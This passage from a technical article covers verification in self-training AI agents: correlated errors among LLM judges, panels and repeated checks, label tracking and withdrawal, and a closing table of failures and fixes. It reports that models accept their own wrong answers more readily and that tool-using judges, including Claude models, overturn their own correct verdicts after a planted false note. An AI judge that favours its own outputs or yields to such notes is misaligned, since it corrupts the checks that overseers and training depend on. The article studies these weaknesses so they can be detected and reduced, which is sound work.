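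Shen and colleagues object that CARE's classifiers rely on signals from the model being trained and may share its biases. Freezing the corrector stops it from drifting with the model, but also prevents it from learning about new kinds of mistake. All the tests were in mathematics, and in most of them the corrector and the model came from the same Qwen family, so they may have shared some errors.

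### When a second judge helps

Asking a second judge to confirm each success helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which two judges with false-positive rates p₁ and p₂ both pass the same failure:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two judges each have a false-positive rate of 20%, they will both pass 4% + 16% × ρ of failures, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is 4% if their errors are independent and 20% if their errors are identical, in which case the second judge adds nothing.

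Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded and both judges pass every success. Training uses only the attempts that both pass:

| Correlation between errors | Failures that both judges pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 74% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 58% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 53% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 36% |

The two middle values, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured from the models' internal activity. In their data, choosing a judge from another family had almost no consistent effect on the number of shared false positives. Accuracy varied so much between individual models that it mattered more than family.

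Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better.

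Repeating a check runs into the same limit. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens when half of all answers are right, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as with independent checks. Some errors may pass every check. If 10% of wrong answers do, at least 9% of accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks the agent adds.

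The agent's own model is an especially poor judge. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested six models on questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others' wrong answers. A different kind of judge may or may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built only to give verdicts made many of the same mistakes as general language models. But *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks an argument step by step with two judges that assess it as a whole, and found that their errors mostly fell on different problems. At least one method got 15 problems wrong, and on 13 of those another method was right. An engineer can find out whether two particular judges make different mistakes only by testing both on the same cases with known answers.

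### When a judge defers to a note

A judge with tools can open the database or run the code instead of relying on the agent's account, but it can still give way to someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with four judges and five sets of tasks. One false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite conclusion overturned up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts.

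In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, then failed the attempt because the note said requirements were unmet. In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. These models were also more likely to give way when they investigated for longer, so telling them to look harder would not be a reliable fix.

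An agent that stores its own labels can create this problem for itself. If it has recorded an attempt as a success and a judge reads that record while reviewing the attempt, the judge may confirm the label without adding independent evidence.

Brown and colleagues tested a one-line instruction warning the judge that earlier verdicts might be unreliable. It reduced the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30% to 12%. The instruction's value therefore depends on how accurate the notes are. None of the four remedies they tested withheld the note until the judge had recorded a verdict, which would keep the two opinions separate.

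### What to track in every round

The most direct safeguard is a fixed set of cases that are labeled outside the loop and never used to train the agent. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked its training labels against reference answers in each round. On one task, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 54.9% for labels that the model produced directly.

When a target is rare, a random sample contains too few positives to measure recall well. A thousand random pump readings would include only about ten real warning signs. An engineer should therefore add readings from just before known failures to measure recall, and use ordinary healthy readings to measure the false-positive rate. The engineer can then use both rates to correct the agent's total count of warning signs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of correction becomes unstable when a judge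 barely distinguishes positives from negatives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a judge labels no cases as failures, no correction can recover the true rate without independent human labels.

Counting the cases admitted to the category in each round takes less work because it needs no labels. A jump in the count would have drawn attention to the pump agent's category when it began to include heavy load, and to NELL's card-game category when it filled with web spam. A sudden rise could also mean that the pump is failing more often, so it justifies inspecting the new members but doesn't prove an error.

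The size of the count is less informative for rare targets, because most of the error then comes from the labeller's false positives, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows.

Finally, the agent needs to be able to withdraw a label. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) notes that standard pseudo-labelling never updates a label once it has entered the training set, even though later versions of the model should be more accurate. *STEAM* (2026), a method for matching drone photographs to satellite images, stores a confidence score and an age with each pseudo-label. A more confident match can replace the label, and the label expires if no new match supports it for a set number of rounds. But the new matches come from the same model, so a wrong label won't expire as long as the model keeps repeating the mistake.

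Deleting a wrong label does not undo what the model learned from it, or remove other labels that the model produced as a result. The agent therefore needs to record which rule, evidence and model version produced each label. It can then delete all the labels that came from the same error and retrain from a model version saved before it.

| Failure | Check that reveals it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
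| The category is too broad | Count the cases admitted each round and inspect a sample of the new ones | Add counterexamples, narrow the label rule and withdraw the affected labels |
| The agent ignores the base rate | Measure precision on cases in their natural proportions | Correct the prior odds |
| Relabelling hides bad luck | Compare predicted success with the results of fresh attempts | Use importance weights and some randomly chosen goals |
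| A confirmation loop forms | Test every round on a fixed set of outside-labelled cases | Check labels with tools, buy true labels or use a frozen corrector, and discard doubtful labels |
| Outcomes arrive late | Compare early labels with final labels for the same cases | Wait longer or model the delay |
| The agent's actions hide outcomes | Count how many flagged cases ever get an outcome | Inspect cases or leave a random few alone, where that is safe |
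| Judges share errors or defer to earlier verdicts | Test them on the same known cases, with and without a misleading note | Use a different source of evidence and record each verdict separately |
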